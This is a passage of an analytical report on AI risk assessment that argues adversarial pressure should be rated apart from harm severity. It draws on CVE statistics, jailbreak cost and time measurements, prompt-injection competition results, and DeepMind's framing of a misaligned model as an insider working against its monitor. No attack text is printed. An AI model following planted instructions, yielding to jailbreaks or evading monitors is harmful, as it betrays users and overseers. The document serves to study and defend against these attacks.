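The keyless entry system, by contrast, would probably get no safety rating above ordinary quality management, because unlocking a parked car injures nobody. The security assessment would show that thieves can easily extend the signal from a key inside the house. But the feasibility rating in ISO/SAE 21434 measures only how easy an attack is, and the standard doesn't score how many people want to carry it out. Two equally easy attacks with equal impact therefore get the same risk value, even if thieves attempt one every night and nobody has ever tried the other.

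### Few software flaws attract attackers

Software flaws provide a rough test of whether attackers choose by severity. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, and that about 1.4% of flaws are exploited. VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for the year. Its researchers think that people found most of the new flaws with the help of AI, according to Loupia (2026) in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that by July attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws discovered with AI. The exploited share of all flaws was similar in 2025. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that VulnCheck found 422 exploited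 flaws among more than 40,000 that year.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because more organisations can now register flaws, which inflates the published total. Counts of exploited flaws also vary a lot. Google found only 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Official lists can also miss attacks. VulnCheck's *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on eight flaws in widely used medical records software, and none of those flaws were on the US government's list. Still, in every count, the great majority of flaws have no known attack.

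A low rate of attack doesn't show that severity is a bad guide, since attackers might choose only the worst flaws. The security association FIRST, which maintains scores for both severity and attack, has tested this. Its Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how easy it is to exploit and how much damage that could do. Its Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses data on past attacks, among other things, to estimate the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST applied each score to about 139,000 flaws, of which attackers exploited about 3,900 in October 2023:

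| Which flaws to repair | Share of all flaws | Share of exploited flaws included | Share of repairs that fixed an exploited flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity (CVSS) of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| Attack probability (EPSS) of 10% or more | 3% | 63% | 65% |

Severity helps somewhat to predict which flaws attackers will exploit. They exploited about 4% of the flaws that scored 7 or more and about 1.2% of the rest. But a company that repaired every flaw scoring 7 or more would make 80,000 repairs to fix about 3,200 exploited flaws, and would still miss nearly one exploited flaw in five. In early September 2026, Zero Day Clock showed which flaws attackers were trying to exploit. Most of those it labelled scored above 9, but one scored 6.1.

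The forecast misses more than a third of exploited flaws, and it doesn't measure harm. Attackers may be almost certain to exploit a flaw on an empty test server, even though the attack would do no damage. An owner therefore needs the forecast to see which flaws attackers will probably use soon, and a severity score adjusted for what the affected machine does to see which of those attacks would do damage.

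CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, combined both kinds of evidence in a June 2026 directive without adding up scores. As Cornelißen describes, federal agencies must ask whether the internet can reach the affected system, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. Only the question about control concerns harm. The answers determine the repair deadline, which is three days in the worst case.

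Such ratings go out of date quickly. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number of urgent repairs may grow more slowly than the number of flaws. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reports that researchers found the workload stays flat for companies that repair only flaws that attackers use or probably soon will.

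### Where AI frameworks put attacks

Microsoft's Exploitability Index estimates how likely attackers are to exploit flaws that the company has fixed, and a separate scale rates how severe a flaw is. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* counts altering an input as a security flaw if it consistently produces wrong outputs and has a demonstrable effect on security, which is close to the definition of a bypass. The severity depends on how the product uses the wrong output. The flaw is out of scope if only the attacker sees that output, and more severe if the output affects decisions about other people. Severity does not depend on how many people would want to exploit the flaw.

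NIST published the final AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after the consultation in which Cattell asked for time-to-bypass and response time. The framework uses the usual definition of risk and lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Attacks such as evasion and poisoning come under "secure and resilient", a characteristic that organisations should evaluate and document. The framework has no equivalent of time-to-bypass. Its safety metrics include response times for failures, but do not distinguish deliberately caused failures from unintended ones.

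The generative AI profile of July 2024 applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. One of its twelve risks, information security, covers both people who use a model to attack other computers and people who attack the model itself. An example of the second is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads so that it follows them against its user's wishes. The profile recommends red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a system, but an organisation that records one overall finding for information security could easily confuse a model that helps hackers with one that hackers can control.

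NIST's later work focuses more on attackers. The 2025 edition of Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, published in December 2025, treats securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI as separate areas, and proposes priorities for individual security measures. NIST has also been adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI.

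None of these documents gives an AI system a risk grade, so adversarial pressure cannot raise one. The closest equivalent in the US federal system is the impact level of low, moderate or high, which is based on how much harm a security breach could do and determines an agency's minimum security controls. NIST's general guide included separate scales for attackers a decade before the AI framework came out, but an organisation that follows only the framework does not have to use them.

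### MIT's survey and its repository

Researchers at MIT and elsewhere have produced two large studies of AI risks, each covering something the other omits. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 risks might be by 2030. They divided their probability among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, which could mean more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. For 18 of the 24 risks, their average probability of catastrophe was 10% or more if organisations and governments continued as they were.

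The 24 risks include attacks on AI systems and the use of AI by criminals and states against people. But the experts did not rate attackers' motivation, skill, access or attempts for any of the risks. They gave the same kind of estimate for the risk of cyberattacks and weapons as for the risk of false information that AI systems spread inadvertently. Both risks were among the five with the most severe expected harm.

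Even in a future with practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts still put the probability of catastrophe above 10% for cyberattacks and weapons, but also for environmental harm and for inequality and unemployment. A risk can evidently be hard to reduce even without an adversary, so the presence of one has to be assessed separately from these estimates.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) classifies risks by intention but not by severity. It collects 1,612 descriptions of risks from 65 earlier classifications. About 34% describe the risk as intentional, 35% describe it as unintentional, and the remaining 31% don't make it clear.

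"Intentional" is much broader than "adversarial". It covers any harm that a person or an AI system expects to cause while pursuing a goal, including deepfake scams, which don't require an attack on the generator. About 550 entries are classed as intentional, but only about 110 (7% of the total) concern weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them. The percentages measure how often earlier writers described a risk, not how often it happens or how hard anyone is trying to cause it.

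The survey uses the repository's 24 categories, so a researcher could combine the two to see which severe risks involve intention. However, the repository's label is the same for a teenager and an intelligence service.

### What separate ratings cost

A car maker that applies both standards to its steering unit pays for two analyses, often by teams with different training and vocabulary. But the safety part of the impact rating in ISO/SAE 21434 follows the severity classes of ISO 26262, so engineers can do that part once. Separate ratings can also save work later, because when somebody publishes an attack, the security team can revise its feasibility rating without reanalyzing what happens when a car swerves.

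Safety engineers try to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security engineers protect the system itself from outside harm. Khlaaf argues that a threat can count as one type of hazard, so a safety assessment can often include the analysis of attackers when harm is the main concern. Combining the two would avoid some duplication and help bridge the divisions she describes between the two communities. But her proposed assessment multiplies probability by severity, and she considers the probability of failure in AI systems an unsolved problem. A team that adopted it would still need to record the attacker separately.

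Even with good records, safety and security teams can want opposite things. Safety engineers want an emergency exit to unlock when the power fails, while security engineers want it to stay locked. Safety engineers want to test a changed controller thoroughly before it goes back into a plant, which may take months, but security engineers want to close a known bypass this week. A shut-off that stops the plant at the first sign of trouble makes accidents less likely but gives a saboteur an easy way to halt production.

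The benefit agency would face a similar dispute over how many times a claimant may try the face check. A limit of three attempts would slow impostors, but it would also lock out genuine claimants with poor cameras or old photographs, some of whom need the money for rent. The agency would see from separate ratings that both problems are serious, but someone would still have to choose the limit.

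## General-purpose models: one system, many uses, many attackers

A car maker knows what its steering unit does, so its engineers can work out what would happen if somebody took control of it. The developer of a general-purpose model knows much less about how people will use it, because the model can do many kinds of task and other companies build it into their products. The same model may write code for a bank, draft letters for a solicitor and answer questions on a benefits agency's website.

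### The attacker chooses the use

Suppose the agency's chat assistant explains how to fill in a claim. For that purpose, it is fairly harmless, since a wrong answer means somebody has to make a phone call. But the model behind it was also trained on chemistry and programming, and its output depends on what the user types. A thief who fools a card fraud detector only gets a payment approved, while someone who gets past the safeguards of a general-purpose model can choose what to ask for next. The possible harm therefore depends on everything the model can do, whichever website it runs on.

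One bypass can also work in many products, so the number of deployments in the formula for shared weaknesses is very large. Companies often add their own instructions and filters, which may stop an attack that works elsewhere. But even models from different developers share weaknesses. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of the attacks in a large public competition also worked on other models. Products that use the same model presumably share more weaknesses.

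Running a model on the developer's own servers partly offsets this, because every product sends its requests there and one repair protects them all. If forty companies each ran a copy of the same spam filter, each would have to install the repair itself.

### Three situations that need separate records

People speak of "attacks" on or with a general-purpose model in three quite different situations:

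| Situation | Who attacks | Who suffers | Does the model fail? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak | The user | Whoever the forbidden answer helps to harm | Yes, it does what its developer trained it to refuse |
| Prompt injection | Someone who wrote material that the model reads | Usually the user | Yes, it follows the hidden instructions |
| Help with attacks on others | The user | A third party | Often not, it does what the user asks |

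All three could happen at the benefit agency. A stranger might jailbreak the website's assistant to get advice on hacking. A claimant might hide instructions in a letter, hoping the caseworker's AI assistant will recommend approval. A fraudster might use some other model, which works normally, to write convincing letters supporting false claims.

A jailbreak often comes before help with an attack, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) mentions malicious requests that models answered without one. Different attacks also need different defences. Checking customers' identities should deter some people from jailbreaking a model, but it won't stop a stranger who plants instructions on a web page, because that attacker doesn't need an account.

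### What it costs to find a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models by having experts pose as attackers. The experts record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request. This measure is similar to Cattell's time-to-bypass, but it counts hours of expert work instead of days since release, so it is informative even if nobody else has tried to attack the system.

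By the end of 2025 the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In one comparison, which used requests about biological misuse, the experts took 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than 7 hours to jailbreak another released six months later. The first took less time because somebody had already published the weakness, while the second required a new jailbreak. The later model's safeguards made a jailbreak take about forty times as long to find, but once found, it worked about as well as the first.

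The time a jailbreak takes also depends on what the attacker wants. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some developers have added monitors that look only for dangerous biology, where the harm could be extreme and few ordinary users have a reason to ask. A single figure for a model's resistance to jailbreaks would hide this variation. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team also needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

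The institute found almost no relationship between how capable models are and how well they resist attacks. It compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded, and capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks the rest mostly reflects how much effort developers put into their defences.

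FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, estimates the dollar cost of searching for jailbreaks. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models, using automated combinations of known techniques. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

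| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | $58, or $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |

These estimates assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools. For some models, an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold, so a skilled attacker might well pay less.

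An attacker can also switch models. Someone whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5 for the price of a restaurant meal, so Fable 5's expensive safeguards achieve little by themselves for any task that both models can do. Safeguards achieve much more when only the best-defended models can do the task. The developer of the most capable model therefore has the most to gain from strong safeguards, but only until other models catch up.

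Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, so it would have earned a perfect score in an assessment that used only direct requests. The researchers then tried three jailbreaks, which took an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes, and between 98% and 100% of the requests succeeded in every domain. The jailbroken model also did nearly as well as before on biology, chemistry and coding tasks.

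Somebody had posted the 15-minute jailbreak on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Because the jailbreak predated the new model, the time-to-bypass was zero. It worked on the new model without any changes and succeeded on every request.

The opposite pattern is also possible. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card, which is a developer's report on its tests of a new model, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Results for direct requests are separate from results for determined attackers, and a developer has to publish both.

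### Prompt injection and the number of attempts

In 2025 the AI security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to make AI agents break their rules. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending emails or running programs, as well as answer questions. People made about 1.8 million attempts, and about 60,000 (3%) succeeded. Zou reports that participants breached every agent, including those from ten leading laboratories. Possible violations included posting passwords on social media and erasing a user's files.

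An average failure rate of 3% per attempt could still lead to complete failure, because participants could keep trying. Most participants were presumably not criminals, and a real attacker who risked losing an account or being arrested might have given up sooner.

Gray Swan held a later competition on prompt injection alone. Over three weeks, 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, again about 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

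The attack success rate for Opus 4.5 depended heavily on who was attacking. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan test, which used only very strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, about nine times the rate in the competition. Some of the difference may come from the competition's stricter rule about hiding the harm, but a buyer could not have guessed either number from the other.

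Developers have begun to report what happens when an attacker tries again. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results for one attempt and for fifteen. The last column below shows what the formula for repeated attempts would predict if every attempt had the same chance of success:

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction |
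| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder's figures) | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder's figures) | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |

Repeated attempts raised the attacker's success rate every time, but by less than the formula predicts, probably because some tasks are much harder to hijack than others. Schaeffer and colleagues found similar variation among harmful prompts. A developer who applied the formula to the single-attempt success rate would therefore overestimate how often a persistent attacker succeeds, but publishing only the single-attempt rate would greatly understate it.

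Safeguards outside the model make attacks less likely to succeed, but repeated attempts still often work. VentureBeat reports figures from a system card that Anthropic released in February 2026 for a model that operates a computer through its graphical interface. Without these safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With them, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time.

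According to Schneier on Security, prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A commenter there disputes the general claim, because the paper behind it is about jailbreaks and a different kind of model might separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. Either way, attacks now succeed rarely enough to change how much effort an attacker needs. Within fifteen attempts, an attacker was ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5.

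A real attacker may have less feedback than these participants did. Someone who plants instructions on a web page often cannot tell which agents read them or why an attack failed. But the page costs almost nothing and keeps working without further effort. If agents read it 100,000 times and followed the instructions 0.2% of the time, 200 users would be harmed without having done anything unusual.

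### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so anyone may use it, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, confirms that the more permissive safeguards of Mythos are the only difference. The pair comes close to a controlled comparison, in which capability stays fixed and exposure to attackers changes:

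| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underlying model | The same | The same |
| Who may use it | Everyone | Vetted organisations |
| Safeguards for hacking and biology | They block or limit risky work | More permissive |
| Likely source of jailbreaks | Any customer | An insider, an impostor or a stolen account |
| Likely source of prompt injection | Anything the model reads | Anything the model reads |

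A successful jailbreak of Fable could be about as harmful as the misuse of Mythos, since the UK institute's experts usually got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But to protect Fable, the owner needs classifiers that withstand jailbreak attempts from a very large public, and people who can repair them quickly. For Mythos, the owner needs to vet a relatively small number of customers carefully, secure their accounts and monitor what they do. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos customers must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

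The bottom row of the table is the same for both because vetting a hospital's researchers doesn't screen the web pages their agent reads. An assessor who recorded only "low exposure" for Mythos would miss this.

Fable's safeguards also hinder legitimate users. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks in which the safeguards intervened. The effect was small on this test but could be much larger for a security engineer whose everyday work triggers a classifier. Anthropic offers the vetted version for such people.

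Events of the previous summer showed how a developer that controls access can respond to a jailbreak. A jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 12 June and the return to 1 July. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The 19 days between the dates include a dispute with the government, so they are a poor measure of response time, but the withdrawal shows that Anthropic could stop everybody from using the model while it worked on a repair.

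### When nobody can recall the model

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the numbers the model learned in training, on 4 November 2026 (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Anyone with enough computing power can now run a copy, and Moonshot can neither repair that copy nor switch it off. It can release a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. The response time in the formula for total loss therefore has no upper limit.

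Moonshot had prepared for this by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement and left the rest available to the public.

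Leaving dangerous data out of training is still a sensible safeguard for a model that its developer cannot recall. Once people have the weights, they can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any separate monitor. Knowledge the model never acquired is harder to add, though an attacker could try to teach it. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on this approach in open protein models. Leaving out dangerous data worked well and did little other damage, but further training could sometimes undo it. Protein models differ a lot from Kimi, so the finding is only weak evidence of what determined people could do with Moonshot's model.

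Open weights also let attackers search for a bypass in private, as malware authors do with a copy of an antivirus product. Davies estimates that open models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Struppek and colleagues accessed DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service. The company could in principle block the old jailbreak quickly on that service, but not in copies that people have already downloaded.

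Safeguards on closed models give defenders time to prepare. The UK institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious people can easily use it. Hospitals and software companies can use this time to repair their systems, but it may be short. The institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier, whereas open models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025.

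### What the EU rules measure

The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models by capability, using the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as its test results and number of business users.

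Article 55 then requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce any systemic risks found. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. These duties apply even if the model has an open licence. As with high-risk systems, the law addresses attackers only after the model has been classified. This order works better here because the threshold covers the models whose jailbreaks could do the most damage, and because Article 55 explicitly requires adversarial testing.

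Training compute is easy to count and doesn't change after release, but it was the same for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which need different protection. A small model below the threshold may also face heavy attack. If a company gives it access to a million people's email, criminals have a good reason to try prompt injection, even if the model can provide little information about biology. The law would not normally require the model's developer to do any adversarial testing.

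Separate rules apply to systems built from models. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a broadly marketed system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out the listed uses, especially where the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and foreseeable. The draft thus treats a general system as having no single purpose and makes the provider responsible for narrowing it.

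A provider can narrow its system's intended uses in the documentation, but this does not prevent jailbreaks. The high-risk uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act are things that employers, schools and public authorities do, while someone who jailbreaks a chat assistant usually wants something not on the list, such as working malware. A provider could therefore keep its assistant out of the high-risk class by excluding every listed use, without making it any harder to attack.

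Under the draft, the benefit agency could also take on a provider's duties if it took a general-purpose system that was not high-risk and used it to decide claims, because it would have changed the system's intended purpose. The agency would then be responsible for how well the model resists prompt injection, even though it didn't train the model and cannot repair it. Its response time would depend on the developer's, so it would need to ask about the developer's response time before signing the contract.

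### Who the adversary is

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to harms severe enough to damage humanity. They sort risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intentions, since that largely determines which defences work:

| Risk | Who is the adversary | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | The user | A hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure |
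| Misalignment | The AI system | The system gives convincing answers that it has learned are wrong |
| Mistakes | Nobody | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance |
| Structural risks | No single party | Competition leads many organisations to a bad result |

This is the clearest recognition by a leading developer that adversarial pressure should be assessed separately. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to work well against mistakes because no adversary is involved. They consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than from misuse or misalignment and leave it out of the paper. Severity alone could not separate the four kinds of risk, because all of them could in principle end in catastrophe.

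Prompt injection fits the grouping awkwardly because the attacker is neither the user nor the AI system, and the user is usually the victim. One passage describes misuse more loosely, as a human deliberately using a system to cause harm, which might include someone who plants instructions in a document. Shah and colleagues allow for such cases by saying that their groups overlap and do not cover everything.

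Misalignment also extends the idea of adversarial pressure, because the adversary is the model itself. Shah and colleagues recommend treating a possibly misaligned system as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring. The monitor is then the defence the model would attack, and the model's capability determines how skilled an adversary it is. A more capable model could do more harm and would also be harder to stop, so the ratings for harm severity and adversarial pressure would rise together for this risk, and one measurement of capability might serve for both.

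### The case for grading by capability

Shah and colleagues also give the best reason for starting with capability, whoever the adversary is: developers cannot wait to observe severe harms "in the wild" before deciding how to prevent them. Spam filters improved because their owners could tolerate losing a few thousand messages while they learned. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, the first successful attack might cause the epidemic that the safeguards were meant to prevent. It would be a serious mistake to give such a model a low rating because nobody had yet misused it.

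Developers can also test capability before release, when there are no attackers to observe yet. Google DeepMind first checks whether a model could help cause severe harm, and adds safeguards against misuse only if it could. This saves effort on models that lack dangerous capabilities. Developers also have to decide whether to publish a model's weights without knowing who will download them over the next ten years.

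These arguments rule out rating adversarial pressure by counting past attacks, but an assessor can judge it before any attacks occur. Before release, the developer knows whether the public will have access, whether users can try thousands of times, whether they can see why an attempt failed, whether anyone could recall the model, and roughly what a successful attack would be worth. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differed in public access from the day they came out.

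Measuring capability also takes judgement. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, expert teams using the model had 16 hours to work on a difficult biology project. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what result would have changed it. A compute threshold avoids this problem, but compute is less relevant than capability.

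A capability grade also doesn't indicate how strong the safeguards have to be. Shah and colleagues ask a red team to try to defeat the safeguards, and give it advantages such as full knowledge of the defences, because real attackers may put in much more effort than the testers. Choosing those advantages requires estimating attackers' skill, access and persistence. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming can now measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to turn this measurement into an estimate of the overall risk.

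## A two-part rating tried on eight systems

Two groups of researchers have tried to account for attackers in a numerical risk score for AI systems. One score covers every kind of failure and adds an amount for exposure to attack, while the other covers only attacks.

### CORTEX: a single score for every kind of failure

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, sorted more than 1,200 incidents from a public database into 29 groups, such as prompt injection, leaks of personal data and demographic bias. They gave each group a likelihood *L*, based mainly on how often it appears in the database, and an impact *I*, both on scales up to 5. They then converted these into a number *U* between 0 and 1 and added five modifiers:

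- *U* = 1 − e^(−3*LI*/25)
- score = 0.35*U* + 0.15*C* + 0.15*G* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*E* + 0.15*R*

*C* stands for the sensitivity of the setting, *G* for how strictly the law or the organisation oversees the system, *T* for technical exposure, *E* for exposure through deployment, such as public access, and *R* for the risk that remains after safeguards. All five run from 0 to 1.

For a public chat assistant, prompt injection has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4, while demographic bias from training data has a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5. Both have a product of 20 and a score of 0.756, which counts as high risk. Only prompt injection needs an attacker. From the scores alone, an owner cannot tell that prompt injection calls for people who can close bypasses quickly, while bias calls for better training data.

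The exposure modifiers don't help here, because Muhammad and colleagues gave all 29 groups the same values. *T* can also rise because a model is biased, drifts or makes decisions nobody can explain, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean there is an attacker.

Exposure has little influence on the total. In the default ranges for general-purpose AI, raising both exposure modifiers from their lowest to their highest values adds 0.06 to the score, while doing the same with sensitivity and oversight adds 0.105. Sensitivity and oversight partly follow the classes of the EU AI Act, so spam filters get some of the lowest values for both, however many people are attacking them. An organisation may choose other weights, but as long as it adds the values together, a low value for one modifier can offset a high value for another.

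### FRAME: a score for each attack

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, leave accidents out. The owner of a system picks one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers questions about what that attacker could do and how bad various results would be. Software then scores a long list of attacks. Leaving aside some rescaling, the calculation is:

- likelihood = feasibility × success rate in published research
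- risk = 10 × likelihood × impact

Feasibility depends on what the attack requires. An attack that needs the model's numerical scores, for example, gets a risk of zero if the system shows outsiders only its decisions.

Shapira and colleagues tried this on six working systems, including one that ranks product reviews for an online shop. They chose an attacker who poses as a buyer. The top risk, at 5.98 out of 10, was that this person would submit many versions of a review and learn from their positions on the page which wording the model ranked higher. Training a copy of the model on public reviews came next, at 5.59. Attacks that slow the system down scored below 3.

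The system's owners agreed with this ranking, and three specialists gave it 9 out of 10 for accuracy. But the ranking was based on the owners' own answers, and the specialists saw it before they judged it. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had first ranked the attacks themselves. The success rates also come from academic experiments, more than half of them in computer vision, and may not apply well to criminals attacking a shop.

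FRAME multiplies likelihood by impact, and any such formula partly hides the distinction between pressure and severity. This matters less than it would in a general risk grade, because a system's owner mostly uses FRAME to decide which attack on the system to deal with first.

A bigger gap is that the questionnaire covers what an attacker can do but not what they would gain, how many attackers there are or how quickly the owner could respond. Two shops with the same software could get the same feasibility scores even if sellers pay for fake reviews at only one of them. The three specialists noticed part of this gap and suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs.

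### Five questions about the attacker

A simpler rating could keep severity out altogether and cover only adversarial pressure. The one below gives up to two points for each of five answers, with more points for more pressure:

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does one success gain the attacker? | Nothing | A little money, or an audience | Hundreds of dollars, a job or control of an account |
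| What access and feedback do attackers have? | They cannot influence the input | They can, but learn little or learn it late | They soon see the result, or can test a copy |
| What does a failed attempt cost? | A great deal, such as a likely arrest | An account, a stolen card or an hour's work | Almost nothing |
| Can attackers reuse a bypass? | Hardly ever | For a while, or in some cases | Many times and in many places |
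| Who is likely to try? | Almost nobody | Many amateurs or a few experts | Many people, including organised groups |

Six points or more count as high pressure. If gain or access scores zero, pressure is low whatever the other answers, because an attack needs both a motive and a way in. The cutoff of six is arbitrary, and adding points loses information here too. The owner should keep the five answers, because different answers suggest different defences. For instance, a limit on attempts helps most where an attacker loses almost nothing by failing, and helps little where each attempt already uses up a stolen card.

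Response time gets its own rating because it is a property of the defence. If it were a sixth question, a company could hire faster engineers and appear to have fewer attackers. Fast repairs may eventually discourage attackers by making each bypass worth less, but the owner should record that effect only after it happens.

The ratings below are illustrative judgements about typical uses, not measurements. Harm severity means how bad one ordinary failure would be. The sepsis alert warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection. A farmers' cooperative uses the crop forecast to book storage.

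| System | Gain | Access | Cost | Reuse | Attackers | Pressure | Harm severity | Likely response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam filter | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | High (9) | Low | Days |
| Card-fraud detector | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | High (6) | Low | Weeks |
| Hate-speech classifier | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | High (7) | Low | Days |
| Remote identity check | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | High (9) | High | Months |
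| CV screener | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | High (6) | High | Months, if ever |
| Sepsis alert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Low (1) | High | Months |
| Crop forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low (0) | Low | Until harvest |
| Assistant with email access | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | High (9) | High | Depends on the developer |

Some failures do much more harm than ordinary ones. A spam filter that misses a phishing message can let criminals into a company, and a hate-speech classifier can miss a call for violence. An owner who expects many such cases should rate severity high.

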